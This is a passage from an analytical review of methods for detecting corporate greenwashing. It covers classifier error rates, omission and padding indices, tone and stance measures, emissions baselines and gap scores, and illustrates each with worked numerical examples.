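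It doesn't help when the errors depend on a company's industry or style. Suppose a model has learned to treat numbers as a sign of specificity. A utility writes about its plans in megawatts and tonnes, while a bank describes its lending rules in words. The model misreads 10% of the utility's specific paragraphs as vague, but 35% of the bank's. For both companies, it misreads 20% of the vague paragraphs as specific. If 40% of each company's commitments are vague, the scores are

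utility: 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.38

bank: 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.53

The bank looks much vaguer although there is no real difference, and a longer report would only make the wrong result more precise. A regression with a term for each company removes a constant bias but not one that changes, for example when the bank hires new writers or adopts a reporting template with more tables.

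Some evidence suggests that climate models depend on particular words in this way. Calamai and colleagues tested ClimateBERT's climate detector on two nearly identical sentences, one about a company that produced 10 million computers and the other about one that produced 10 million solar panels. The model classified only the solar panel sentence as climate-related. A solar manufacturer's routine production figures could therefore count toward its climate score. Their survey also describes an experiment on green claims in tweets, in which swapping characters or words misled the classifiers.

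### When the passages are rare

Researchers often test a classifier on data in which the two labels are about equally common. In real documents, the passages they want may be rare, and the classifier then does much worse. In the survey's example, a model's F1 falls from 90% on balanced data to 47% when only 5% of the passages are positive.

The fall comes from false alarms. Suppose the model finds 90% of the positive passages and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 50 of 1,000 passages are positive, it flags 45 of them, along with 95 of the 950 negative ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged passages are positive, so precision is 0.32. With a recall of 0.90, that gives an F1 of 0.47. Using the share of flagged passages to estimate how common positive passages are would give 14% instead of 5%.

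How much this matters depends on how the results are used. An analyst who reads every flagged passage can accept false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases, but a researcher who publishes the count or names the companies can't.

For the Cheap Talk Index, rarity is mainly a problem in finding the paragraphs about climate, since vague paragraphs aren't rare among climate commitments. In one study of bank reports that the survey cites, only about 5% of the text was climate-related. At that rate, 1,000 paragraphs would include 50 about climate. A detector that correctly classified 98% of the climate paragraphs and 98% of the others would select 49 of those 50, along with 19 about something else, so about 28% of its selection would be off the subject.

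The next classifier, which picks out commitments, would remove some of these, but it has an F1 of only 81. Its guidelines don't explain how to handle company values, governance structures or existing processes, according to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, which attributes nine of the 20 errors sampled for this task to unclear guidelines. A statement of values mistaken for a commitment will usually be vague, so it raises the company's index even if the company has promised nothing.

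### Whether larger language models do better

The models in the table above are small or old by current standards. *Climate-Eval* (Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on the specificity labels, the largest with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models averaged a macro F1 of 58 when given only an instruction, and 69 when the instruction included five labelled examples. The two best models, Mistral 24B and Llama 3.3 70B, both improved from 75 to 79.

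The models may have learned something from the examples about the labellers' standards that the definition leaves out. But the evidence for this is weak, because examples raised the average across the whole benchmark by almost as much. With examples, the best open models scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned models in the earlier comparison, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in those results.

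Kurfalı and colleagues left out commercial models because of their cost. In *ESGPT*, Lee and Kim (2026) compared 35 models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 21 tasks about environmental, social and governance text. Their own model, which has only 8 billion parameters, had the highest overall accuracy, 66.96%. It also did best on the group of tasks about commitments, such as recognising a net-zero target or working out when a promise falls due. This is indirect evidence about specificity, which is at most one part of that group. Their model also had an advantage because its training and test passages, though different, came partly from the same families of datasets, which let it learn the labellers' conventions.

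In one of Lee and Kim's examples, the models had to rate the impact of A.P. Møller's purchase of a company that makes recyclable food packaging. The official answer was "high", but the DeepSeek model answered "medium" and the GPT model answered "low". Lee and Kim count both as errors, though a reasonable person could defend either answer.

Stronger models have appeared since these tests, and they may well apply a written definition more carefully. But errors in the labels still limit what a test can show. If the labels are right 79% of the time, as in the example of three readers who vote, a model that was always right would match only 79% of them. A model could score higher only by reproducing some of the labellers' mistakes.

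More training on climate text doesn't help much either. In *Climate-ModernBERT*, Yu, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a newer type of model on up to 6.4 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of climate text. Their best version scored 71.5 on specificity, against 67.8 for ClimateBERT. Both figures are lower than the earlier 77 partly because they are F1 scores for one of the two labels, while the 77 is a weighted average over both. In the same tests, ClimateBERT was nearly perfect when the task was to detect whether something definite was in the text. It scored 99.1 at telling whether a paragraph contains a net-zero target, another reduction target or neither.

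### Splitting specificity into parts

Researchers could therefore replace the single question with several that are easier to check, by asking separately whether the paragraph gives an amount, a date, a baseline and the responsible unit of the company. The answers for the invented paragraphs would be as follows.

| Paragraph | Amount | Date | Baseline | Responsible unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane leaks | Half | 2028 | 2023 | Pipeline division |
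| Heart of everything we do | – | – | – | – |
| Credit committee | – | – | – | Credit committee |
| Low-carbon cement | – | 2030 | – | – |

The two borderline paragraphs each have one of the four parts, but different ones. Readers might still disagree about whether one part is enough, but they could see what they disagreed about. A researcher could also publish the four answers and let others set their own threshold.

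Some of the tools already exist. Schimanski and colleagues used a question-answering model to extract the target year, percentage and baseline year from passages about emission targets, according to Calamai and colleagues' survey. Lee and Kim include a task that sorts promises by when someone could verify them: already, within two years, in two to five years, or later. In *Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks*, Ong, Mao and colleagues (2025) have labellers mark each action as planned, implemented or indeterminate. These labels would separate promises from finished projects, which the Cheap Talk Index counts together. They wouldn't replace the questions about detail, because a firm commitment to improve the welfare of the local community this year counts as planned under the paper's rules.

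Even simple questions need careful wording. The best model in *Climate-Eval* scored only 60 at recognising net-zero and reduction targets when given just an instruction, but 89 when also given five examples. The answer format matters too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* quotes a company that plans to cut emissions by 55% by 2030 and to zero by 2050. This is both a reduction target and a net-zero target, but the dataset allows only one label. A program that extracts amounts and dates should be able to record two of each.

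Errors also add up when a researcher recombines the parts. A program that gets each of the four right 95% of the time, independently, gets all four right only 81% of the time. That is little better than the present classifier, although a reader can check a missing baseline against the text in seconds and correct any error.

The four parts suit numerical targets better than policies. "From January we will finance no new coal mines" needs no baseline, but a reader would want to know whether the ban covers loans to the mines' parent companies. Researchers would need a separate list of questions for such policies. They would also have to measure agreement on each question, because readers who always agree about dates may still disagree about whether "our operations teams" names a responsible unit.

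## Omission, tone and stance as signs in the text

A report can mislead even if every commitment in it is specific. Suppose an airport's report promises to cut its terminals' electricity use by 30% by 2030 and to replace its 40 diesel buses by 2028, but never mentions the fuel that departing aircraft burn. The report's Cheap Talk Index would be 0. Researchers have tried to detect misleading reports by looking for missing topics, padding, an unusually positive tone, conflicting positions on policy, and wording typical of liars.

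### Omission

*Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) describes classical economic models of selective disclosure, in which a firm can either disclose what it knows or stay silent, so it releases good news and withholds bad news. To detect a missing topic, a program needs both the text and a list of what the report should contain. That list can come from a reporting standard or from the company's earlier statements.

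*Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (Bingler et al., 2022) takes its list of disclosure topics from the TCFD recommendations. Passages on governance and risk management mostly describe committees and procedures, while those on strategy and on metrics and targets show investors how exposed the company is and what it plans to do about it. In a blog post on the study, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold write that they trained ClimateBERT on more than 17,000 labelled sentences about climate risk and over 300,000 ordinary ones, then applied it to the annual reports of more than 800 companies that support the TCFD.

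These disclosures grew by only about 1.9 percentage points between 2017, when the recommendations were launched, and 2020, mostly in governance and risk management. Companies outside energy and utilities wrote little about strategy and metrics. The researchers call this cherry-picking because companies reported mainly on the least informative topics.

The TCFD's own review found a rise of 6.0 points, but it assessed whether companies disclosed the recommended information at all. If 6 in 100 companies each added one sentence about targets, the TCFD's figure could rise by 6 points while the amount of text hardly changed.

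Measuring the amount of text can mislead because important facts can be short. "We emitted 2.1 million tonnes last year and will halve that by 2035" is one sentence, while a description of the committee that approved the target might fill a page. A company that gives little space to metrics may therefore have reported them briefly rather than left them out. There is some evidence against that explanation from France, which has required detailed climate-risk reporting from large financial institutions since 2016. By 2020, French reports gave much more space to strategy and metrics. This suggests that companies elsewhere could have reported more, although French companies may differ in other ways.

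Companies sometimes leave out a topic that is plainly important. Calamai and colleagues describe a study by Auzepy and colleagues, who found that banks disclosed little about the fossil-fuel industry despite investing heavily in it.

Nicolodi, Paterlini and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Greenwashing*, hold companies to their own earlier statements. They studied European companies that issue green bonds, which are loans from investors to pay for environmental projects. Issuers often say which of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) the money will serve, such as clean energy or clean water. The researchers searched each issuer's later reports for keywords linked to those goals and calculated

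SDG omission index = 1 − goals found / goals declared

If a company declares four goals and its report contains keywords for only two, the index is 0.5. The index covers the 12 goals that match the standard categories of green bond projects. The researchers collected 898 reports by 195 issuers from 2019 to 2023.

Issuers omitted fewer goals when more of their sentences contained SDG keywords. This is partly automatic because both measures use the same dictionary, so a report with more keywords is more likely to contain at least one for each goal. The omission index rose by about 0.03 when the share of environmental sentences presenting climate change as an opportunity rose by 10 percentage points. That is a small change, since a company that declares four goals raises the index by 0.25 when it omits one.

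An issuer can also easily score well on the index. It could list every declared goal in one sentence and score 0 without reporting how it spent any of the money. It could also declare fewer goals. An issuer that declares two goals and covers both scores 0, while one that declares eight and covers six scores 0.25, even though it reports on three times as many. Nicolodi and colleagues present the index as an alert to help regulators decide where to look, and they say it can't prove greenwashing.

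### Padding

Padding surrounds a few facts with a lot of environmental language. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel VAE-DML Fusion Framework for Causal Analysis of Greenwashing*, measure it in 201 Chinese companies that mine minerals or work in related industries. Their "embellishment" score has two parts. The first is the share of a report's words that match a list of 1,749 environmental keywords, which they took partly from Chinese policy documents. The second is a score from 0 to 36 for substantive disclosure, with points for items such as these:

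| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| ISO 14001 certificate for environmental management | 1 |
| Check of the report by a third party | 1 |
| Disclosure of accidents, violations and petitions | 1 for each type |
| Discharge of six pollutants, including carbon dioxide | 1 for each described in words, 2 for each given in figures |
| Treatment of five kinds of pollution | 1 for each described in words, 2 for each given in figures |

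The researchers standardise both parts, which means expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below that year's average, and subtract:

embellishment = standardised keyword share − standardised substantive score

Suppose the average report has 4% environmental words and 15 substantive points, with standard deviations of 1 percentage point and 5 points. A company with 5% environmental words and 10 points scores 1 − (−1) = 2. If it added figures for two pollutants it had never mentioned and described the treatment of a third, it would gain 5 points and its score would fall to 1. A company with 3% environmental words and 5 points also scores 1, because −1 − (−2) = 1, even though it discloses very little and pads nothing. The score therefore doesn't separate padding from omission.

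The substantive score measures what a company discloses, which can be very different from what it does. A smelter that publishes exactly how much sulphur dioxide it releases gets 2 points, however large the amount, and another for admitting that it broke the law. Rewarding candour makes sense in a measure of padding, but a low score on that measure doesn't mean that a company is clean.

Lu and colleagues used the score to test whether companies embellish less when other large shareholders can check the largest one. In the 1,743 real observations, the estimated effect was −0.23 with a standard error of 0.20, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It became statistically significant only after they added 1,743 artificial observations from a neural network trained on the real ones. These add no new evidence about the companies, so the original result is more reliable.

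*DeepGreen* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to separate slogans from real improvements, which a keyword count can't do. The system picks out green keywords from the environmental section of a company's annual report, then classifies each one as symbolic or as referring to a real improvement, with the help of a search for relevant context. The researchers applied it to 9,369 annual reports of Chinese listed companies from 2021 to 2023.

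Earlier studies, on which DeepGreen builds, combine the two counts in a ratio:

score = symbolic keywords / (substantive keywords + 1)

Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero but distorts the ratio when the counts are small. A company with one slogan and no real measures scores 1/1 = 1, the same as a company with ten slogans and nine real measures (10/10 = 1).

The improvements a company describes may not match its actual performance, so Xu and colleagues also use an outside environmental rating in their final yes-or-no label for greenwashing. Companies labeled as greenwashing were more likely to receive environmental penalties, though the link was weaker among large companies. Since a poor rating may predict penalties by itself, the result doesn't show how much the language model's reading of the text contributes.

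### Tone and readability

Researchers also look at how positive a report sounds and how hard it is to read. Gorovaia and Makrominas compared the social responsibility reports of companies that had broken environmental rules with those of companies with clean records. According to Calamai and colleagues, the violators' reports were longer, more positive and less readable, and had more environmental content. One explanation is that violators use positive, hard-to-read prose to hide bad news.

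Length is an unreliable sign. *Style Matters in CSR Reporting*, a research summary from the Canadian accountants' body CPA Ontario, associates longer reports with good performance, which is plausible because a company that has done more has more to write about. Word and sentence counts predicted whether a company performed well or poorly with 81% accuracy, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the companies were good performers. If 80% were, guessing "good" every time would be almost as accurate.

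The evidence on readability is mixed as well. *Does Sustainable Performance Matter for Nonfinancial Disclosure Readability?* reports that Italian listed companies with better environmental performance wrote clearer reports, though it found no such link for social performance or governance. But Calamai and colleagues also cite Clarkson and colleagues, who found that companies with more complex language in their social responsibility reports had higher ratings for social responsibility. The survey suggests that analysts may be rewarding companies for communicating on these issues. A common measure of readability is the Fog index:

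Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

Higher values mean harder text. A report with 25 words per sentence and 20% long words scores 0.4 × 45 = 18. If an editor split every sentence in half, the score would fall to 13, although readers would learn nothing more about the company. The formula also counts "emissions" and "renewable" as long words, which makes almost any climate report look hard to read.

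Readability can change for reasons unrelated to concealment. Pombinho (2025), in *Impression Management in Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting*, found that letters from chief executives became harder to read when companies moved to a newer version of the Global Reporting Initiative's standards. Company size, the length of the letter and the age of the chief executive also affected readability.

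Kang and Kim used a ratio based on positive and negative wording and found that company reports were unusually positive after environmental controversies, according to a survey by Calamai and colleagues. The timing is consistent with companies trying to repair their reputations, but also with companies reporting that they have repaired the damage. For example, a chemical company that replaced its tanks after a spill might truthfully write several positive pages about them. The survey adds that a positive tone may just be a matter of style.

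As a related measure, Nicolodi and colleagues counted the environmental sentences that ClimateBERT labelled as opportunities in each report from their green bond issuers, then standardised the counts within each year. Companies with environmental, social or governance (ESG) controversies averaged 0.26, and the others averaged −0.13. In a model that controlled for company size and ESG rating, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 41% higher odds of a controversy in the same year.

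The link to greenwashing accusations was weaker. It lost statistical significance once the researchers included the ESG rating, and the score didn't predict accusations in the following year. The data contain only 50 accusations, against 208 controversies, so a modest effect would be hard to detect. The researchers also warn that large, well-known companies attract more accusations, and that many controversies are unrelated to what a company publishes.

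This measure captures what a sentence is about more than its tone. Calamai and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which a company says it is ready for extreme weather. A general sentiment model labels the sentence positive, while ClimateBERT labels it a risk. A wind turbine maker has more opportunities to write about than a coal producer, so it could get a high score by describing its business accurately.

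### Stance

A company can support climate action in its sustainability report and oppose it when a government proposes a law. Stance detection can help find such conflicts by labelling whether a text supports or opposes a given claim or policy. Morio and Manning built a dataset for this from LobbyMap, a website that collects evidence of companies' positions on climate policy.

On this dataset, a program must find the pages of a document that take a position, identify the policy, such as a carbon tax, and choose one of five labels from "strongly supporting" to "opposing". Calamai and colleagues report that models scored between 31% and 57.3%, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. The more lenient marking treats "strongly supporting" and "supporting" as the same answer. The work is difficult partly because mistakes add up over the three tasks.

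Labeling errors are especially harmful when the aim is to find contradictions. Suppose a car maker supports a carbon tax in all ten of its documents on the subject, and a program labels each document correctly 90% of the time. The chance that at least one label is wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the program would usually make a consistent company look inconsistent. Someone would have to read the documents with conflicting labels before drawing any conclusion.

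Morio and Manning suggested that companies with mixed positions might be greenwashing, but they didn't test the idea. A real conflict between positions may also have an innocent explanation. A company could support a carbon tax but oppose a biofuel subsidy because it thinks the subsidy would do little for the climate. The evidence is incomplete because LobbyMap was never meant to cover every document. Companies can also work through others, such as think tanks they fund. The survey suggests comparing a company's official position with the claims of these think tanks, which would require records of who funds them.

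### Linguistic profiles of deception

Psychologists have long studied whether liars choose different words from people who tell the truth. Oppong-Tawiah and Webster applied this idea to companies' tweets in *Corporate Sustainability Communication as ‘Fake News’*. They measured features such as word count, specific detail, hedging (words like "may" and "could"), emotion and vividness. They also used theory to define an ideal truthful message and an ideal deceptive one by these features.

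Each profile is a list of numbers, which the method treats as a point in space. A tweet is another point, and its distance from a profile is

distance = √[(difference on feature 1)² + (difference on feature 2)² + …]

An invented example with three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, shows how this works.

| | Detail | Hedging | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful profile | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
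| Deceptive profile | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Tweet | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The tweet's distance from the truthful profile is √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.16) = 0.71. Its distance from the deceptive profile is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.24. The tweet therefore looks deceptive, although the calculation doesn't measure whether the tweet's claims are true.

Calamai and colleagues give a real example of the problem. A tweet that invites people to read about a company's commitment to a low-carbon future, with a link to its website, gets a high greenwashing score, though it makes almost no claim that could be false. The score is probably high because the tweet is short and lacks detail, which is normal for a tweet meant to send readers to another page. A specific but invented figure for last year's emissions at a named plant could get a low score.

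The theory may also transfer poorly to companies. Oppong-Tawiah and Webster cite, among other studies, one on true and false statements by prisoners. A prisoner speaks for himself, but a communications department may write a company's tweet and a lawyer may edit it. The researchers found that a higher greenwashing score was associated with weaker financial performance, but a struggling company might also write bland tweets without deceiving anyone.

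Other researchers look for particular excuses, such as denying responsibility or denying that anyone was harmed. The survey describes one dataset of such excuses on which even human readers reached an F1 of only about 70%.

### Which signs need a second source

A program can calculate some of these scores from a company's own publications, while others require outside information from the start.

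| Sign | Second source needed to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Missing TCFD topics | None beyond the list of topics |
| SDG omission index | Goals declared for the bond |
| Embellishment | None if the report states its certificates and checks |
| DeepGreen's greenwashing label | Environmental rating |
| Tone, readability and deception profile | None |
| Positive tone after a controversy | News or official records of the controversy |
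| Conflict between public stance and lobbying | Lobbying documents |

Scores based only on a report's text can't show whether a company misled anyone without another source. A gas producer that never mentions methane has left out something important, but a software company probably hasn't. To tell the difference, a program would need information about what each company does. *Detecting Greenwashing Hints in ESG Reports* (2025) scores 150 reports from large German companies for positivity, specificity and internal consistency, then compares the results with an outside measure of performance.

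The second source also has to be independent of the company. The ESG ratings that Nicolodi and colleagues used rely on information companies report about themselves. Companies with controversies had a higher average rating (76.9 out of 100) than those without (65.9).

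## Measuring performance and scoring the gap

A company's climate performance can be measured by its emissions, but there are several ways to count them, and the choice of method can change how companies rank.

### Emission levels, intensity and growth

Here are three invented cement makers:

| Company | Emissions (million tonnes) | Revenue (€ million) | Tonnes per € million | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
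| Ashby | 1 | 500 | 2,000 | 0% |
| Barrow | 6 | 6,000 | 1,000 | +5% |
| Corley | 9 | 6,000 | 1,500 | −10% |

Ashby emits the least, Barrow emits the least for its revenue, and Corley is cutting fastest. A company's total emissions mostly reflect its size. They are useful for judging overall damage, but they make a small, inefficient company look better than a large, efficient one.

Intensity corrects for size but changes with prices. If cement prices rise by 20% and a cement maker produces the same amount in the same way, its emissions per euro of revenue fall by 17%. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki chose 2023 for their study partly because the 2022 energy crisis had distorted revenues that depend on commodity prices. Dividing emissions by tonnes of cement would avoid this problem but rule out comparisons between a cement maker and a railway.

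Measuring performance by emissions growth favors companies that made cuts recently, so a company that made its cuts ten years ago appears to be doing nothing. A company can also reduce its emissions by selling a plant, even if the buyer runs it as before.

All three measures depend on which scopes the researcher includes. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki count only Scopes 1 and 2, although they say that Scope 3 is the larger part of emissions for many industrial and materials companies. They argue that leaving it out probably makes their gaps too small, but adding it would raise some companies' gaps and lower others'. They measure each company against the others in its sector, so the average gap is zero whichever emissions they count.

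### Spending and hiring

Investment shows change earlier than emissions do. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki record the share of capital spending that goes to projects meeting the criteria of the EU taxonomy, a list of activities the EU considers environmentally sustainable. This share measures spending rather than results, and it can rise because a company cuts other projects. If a company spends €20 million of €100 million on qualifying projects and then cancels €50 million of other work, its share doubles from 20% to 40%. Where figures were missing, the researchers used "eligible" spending, which covers any activity on the list, whether or not the project meets the criteria.

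Hiring can also show what a company is preparing to do. *Green Investors and Green Transition Efforts* (Chen, 2022) uses job advertisements to measure performance and talk separately. The idea is that a company needs engineers to convert a factory and communications staff to run an image campaign.

Chen starts from 204 occupations that the US Department of Labor considers affected by the greening of the economy. An occupation counts as talk if fewer than half of its tasks change the environment directly. Green marketer counts as talk because none of its 16 green tasks does so, while solar engineer counts as performance. Some occupations, such as logistics manager, are green only in certain settings, so Chen requires the job advertisement to contain one of 764 environmental keywords. A language model had a slightly higher F1 score than the keywords (0.83 against 0.80), but Chen chose the keywords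 because they gave fewer false alarms, which matter more when green jobs are rare.

On average, 6.51% of a company's job advertisements in a year are for environmental work and 1.16% are for environmental communication. Chen includes any company with more than ten advertisements, so these shares can be unstable when a company posts few. If a company posts eleven, one advertisement for an environmental engineer gives it a 9% share for environmental work, well above the 6.51% average.

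When a company posts more job ads for environmental work than usual, its carbon intensity is lower and it recycles more of its waste. It shows no such improvement when it posts more ads for communication jobs. But among companies in the same industry and year, those with higher carbon intensity post more ads for environmental jobs, probably because they have more to clean up. A researcher who ranked companies' performance by their hiring could therefore put some of an industry's heaviest emitters near the top.

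Chen's division between work and communication is also debatable. Auditing emissions doesn't reduce them, so it counts as communication, and a company that hires auditors can look like one that hires publicists. A company that pays a contractor to install solar panels may not advertise any jobs for that work. Tesla advertised a much larger share of communication jobs than other carmakers between 2016 and 2018, though it made only electric cars.

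### ESG ratings as a measure of performance

ESG ratings are convenient because they already cover thousands of companies. Lublóy and colleagues found that researchers often measure talk with an ESG disclosure score and performance with an ESG rating. About half of the greenwashing measures they reviewed also cover social and governance issues, so a company's good record on employment might offset its heavy emissions.

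Ratings are also affected by what companies say. Chen found that ratings from MSCI, Refinitiv and Sustainalytics were all higher for companies that hired more for communication, with hiring for environmental work held constant. The Sustainalytics rating had no significant link with environmental work.

A gap is harder to detect when the performance rating partly measures talk. Suppose a rating is half talk and half performance, and a company is 2 standard deviations above average on talk and 1 below on performance. Its true gap is 3, but the rating puts its performance at 0.5, so the measured gap is only 1.5. Halving every company's gap would not change the ranking, but real ratings also reflect many other things, which can more easily hide a smaller gap.

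### Self-reported emissions and a "guaranteed" baseline

Emissions figures usually come from the company whose claims the researcher wants to check. Companies calculate most of them by multiplying the amount of an activity by a standard emission factor. A factory that burns 10 million kilowatt-hours of natural gas, at about 0.18 kilograms of carbon dioxide each, reports 1,800 tonnes. An error in its fuel records would make the total wrong too.

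When a company reports nothing, data providers often estimate its emissions from its industry and size. These estimates can't show whether a company is unusually clean or dirty, because they assign it the typical figure for companies like it.

Bose and Bouraoui (2026), in *The Price of Greenwashing*, try to get around self-reporting with a registry of individual facilities, the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. They added up the facilities belonging to each parent company, using a language model to match difficult names, and combined the totals with financial data for 319 companies. A machine-learning model then predicted each company's emissions from its assets, profitability, capital spending, debt and market value. The researchers put a margin around the predictions and describe the result as a mathematically guaranteed baseline of physical emissions.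 Their score is

score = max(0, (predicted emissions − reported emissions) / margin)

If the model predicts 8 million tonnes for a medium-sized company that reports 2.5 million, and the margin is 55 million, the score is 5.5/55 = 0.1.

The margin comes from conformal prediction, which uses the errors in earlier predictions to set a range wide enough to contain, say, 95% of new cases, as long as they resemble the old ones. This guarantee limits how often companies fall outside the range, but it doesn't support Bose and Bouraoui's claim that the lower end is the least a company of that size could possibly emit.

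For large companies, the margin is 271 million tonnes, while the average company in the sample emits 15.6 million. A large company with a prediction of 50 million would have a range from −221 million to 321 million, so even a report of zero would fall inside it. For small companies, the range contained only 89.5% of the test cases, not 95%. That is consistent with 17 out of 19 companies, so the shortfall may be chance.

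A more serious problem is that Bose and Bouraoui use the same EPA figure as both a company's actual emissions and what the company reported. Their score only compares that figure with a prediction based on the company's finances, so a company scores badly if it emits less than predicted. A utility that had replaced its coal plants with wind farms could look deceptive. About 60% of the companies had a positive score, but this isn't evidence of widespread deception, because a few enormous emitters raise the predictions and most honest companies would fall below them.

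Companies with high scores tended to have lower market value relative to assets the following year, which Bose and Bouraoui interpret as investors punishing deception. But market value is also an input to the model. A very high value lowers the predicted emissions and therefore the score, and companies with high values tend to still have them a year later. So some of the link would appear even if investors knew nothing about emissions.

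The registry totals need checking. The largest, 535 million tonnes for one company, would be roughly a twelfth of all US greenhouse gas emissions. The EPA programme also collects figures from fuel suppliers on the emissions from the products they sell, and the totals may include these figures.

Comparing a company's reported figures directly with the registry's would be more useful. If the company reported 3.0 million tonnes for its US sites and the registry's figures for them totaled 3.6 million, a researcher could ask about the difference, which might come from a plant the company only partly owns. The check still wouldn't be fully independent, because facility operators supply the registry's figures.

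### The gap score

As a formula, the usual gap score is

gap = z(talk) − z(performance)

Here z is a standardised score. For emissions, researchers reverse the sign so that a higher z means better performance. Suppose talk scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and emission intensity averages 400 tonnes per € million with a standard deviation of 100. Three invented companies would score as follows.

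| Company | Talk | z(talk) | Intensity | z(performance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunmore | 75 | +2.5 | 250 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Elwick | 50 | 0.0 | 500 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Farley | 40 | −1.0 | 300 | +1.0 | −2.0 |

Dunmore has an excellent record and boasts about it, while Elwick pollutes more than most companies and says an average amount about its record. They have the same gap, but an investor looking for clean companies would prefer Dunmore. A researcher could deal with this by publishing both z-scores, or by calling a company a greenwasher only if its performance is also below average.

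The formula also gives equal weight to one standard deviation of talk and one standard deviation of performance, which is an arbitrary choice. If performance counted double, Dunmore's gap would be −0.5 and Elwick's would be +2.0.

Another fault is that the score ranks companies only against the sample. If every company exaggerated more and gained 20 points on talk, the average would also rise by 20 and no gap would change. The gaps would also stay the same if every company halved its emissions. An average gap of zero therefore doesn't mean that companies are honest on average.

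A company's gap can change sign when only the sample changes. If Elwick were compared with a group of heavier emitters with an average intensity of 600 and the same spread, its z for performance would be +1. If the average for talk stayed the same, its gap would fall from +1 to −1.

Standardising within each sector helps, but sectors can be broad. The industrial sector in Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki's classification includes both airlines and makers of lifts. According to Lublóy and colleagues, the most widely used greenwashing measure, which Yu, Luu and Chen published in 2020, doesn't adequately account for differences between industries, and other researchers have copied its faults.

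A negative gap means that a company ranks higher on performance than on talk. Kim and Lyon (2015) call it brownwashing when a company understates its environmental record. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki explain that a company might do this to avoid political exposure when its investors favour deregulation. Farley could be an example.

But a negative gap is weak evidence that a company is hiding a good record. The median gap in Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki's sample is 0.02, so almost half of the companies are below zero, and they are unlikely to all be hiding good records. Heavy emitters can also have negative gaps. A company with a z-score of −2.5 for talk and −1 for performance has a gap of −1.5, even though its performance is below average.

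### Talk on earnings calls and incidents in the news

*Corporate Greenwashing, Firm Performance, and CEO Incentives* (2024), presented at the GRASFI 2024 conference on sustainable finance, applies a gap score to 4,060 US companies from 2007 to 2021. It measures talk using earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors and analysts, and measures performance using reports of environmental incidents.

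Six co-authors labelled 4,000 climate-related sentences to train a program to recognise green talk, in which a company speaks well of its own environmental efforts. Only 17% of the sentences qualified. The researchers added sentences that were likely to qualify and removed some that didn't, which raised the share to 35%. They then fine-tuned FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text. On test sentences, the model found 88% of the green talk and correctly rejected 92% of the rest. At the original 17% share, about 30% of the sentences it flagged would be false alarms.

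A company's talk is the share of sentences in its calls that the model labels as green talk. The researchers convert this into a percentile among the companies with any green talk that year. For performance, they count incidents found by RepRisk, a data provider that searches more than 100,000 public sources for reports of matters such as pollution and waste. They convert the counts into percentiles and make them negative, so that more incidents mean worse performance. The score is

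score = [talk percentile − (−incident percentile)] / 100

The two minus signs cancel, so the score is the sum of the talk and incident percentiles. A company at the 80th percentile for talk and the 90th for incidents scores 1.7. A company with no green talk scores 0 regardless of its incidents, so scores run from 0 to 2 and can't show brownwashing.

The rule for silent companies creates a large jump in scores. A heavy polluter at the 95th percentile for incidents scores 0 if it says nothing good about its environmental record. Adding one sentence that puts it at the 5th percentile for talk raises its score to 1.0. A company at the 90th percentile for talk and the 10th for incidents also scores 1.0, so this measure, like the standard gap, has trouble separating clean companies that boast from dirty ones that say little.

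The researchers count every company with a score above 0 as a greenwashing firm, and the share of such firms rose from 8.6% in 2014 to 25.1% in 2021. But any company that praises its own environmental efforts on a call scores above 0, so the rise shows only that more companies offered such praise. The researchers attribute the recent increase in scores mainly to talk rather than incidents.

Utilities had the highest average score, 0.91, followed by electrical equipment at 0.34. The percentiles compare companies across all industries, and a utility may own both power stations that cause incidents and wind farms that its managers like to discuss.

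Incident data doesn't come from the companies themselves, which is an advantage, but it covers only problems that became public. A coal plant running normally may cause no incident all year, while a small leak at a famous company makes the news. Counting incidents also gives a minor spill the same weight as a major one.

To check the score, the researchers tested whether it predicts incidents in the following year, and it does. But the score already includes the current year's incidents, which tend to recur, and the regression doesn't control for them. High scores also predict more EPA enforcement, which isn't part of the score. That is better evidence, though a company with many incidents would probably face more enforcement whatever it said on its calls.

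### The same companies under two ratings

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found correlations of 0.38 to 0.71 between ESG agencies' ratings, according to Bose and Bouraoui, and traced 56% of the divergence to differences in measurement. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki tested how this disagreement affects a gap score.

They selected the 50 largest companies in each of four sectors (energy, materials, industrials and utilities) from a broad index of European shares. To measure talk, they converted each company's CDP grade into a number from 0, for an F or no response, to 8, for an A. They then standardised the grades and the emission intensities within each sector to calculate the gap.

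Their measure of talk is therefore a rating and doesn't come from text analysis. CDP's higher questionnaire grades depend partly on how well a company manages its climate risks. A company could have a high grade and a vague annual report, or the reverse.

The gaps have a standard deviation of 1.27. The difference between two standardised scores with correlation r has a variance of 2 − 2r, so the two sides are only weakly correlated, with r about 0.20.

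The researchers then used a regression to examine which company characteristics are associated with larger gaps. The table shows how much the gap differs with each characteristic when the others stay the same. For renewable energy and environmental investment, the difference shown is for a one-standard-deviation increase.

| | CDP grade | CDP grade, without 16 influential companies | LSEG score |
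|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a flagship share index | +0.78 | +0.75 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| TCFD supporter | +0.86 | +0.52 (borderline) | +0.93 |
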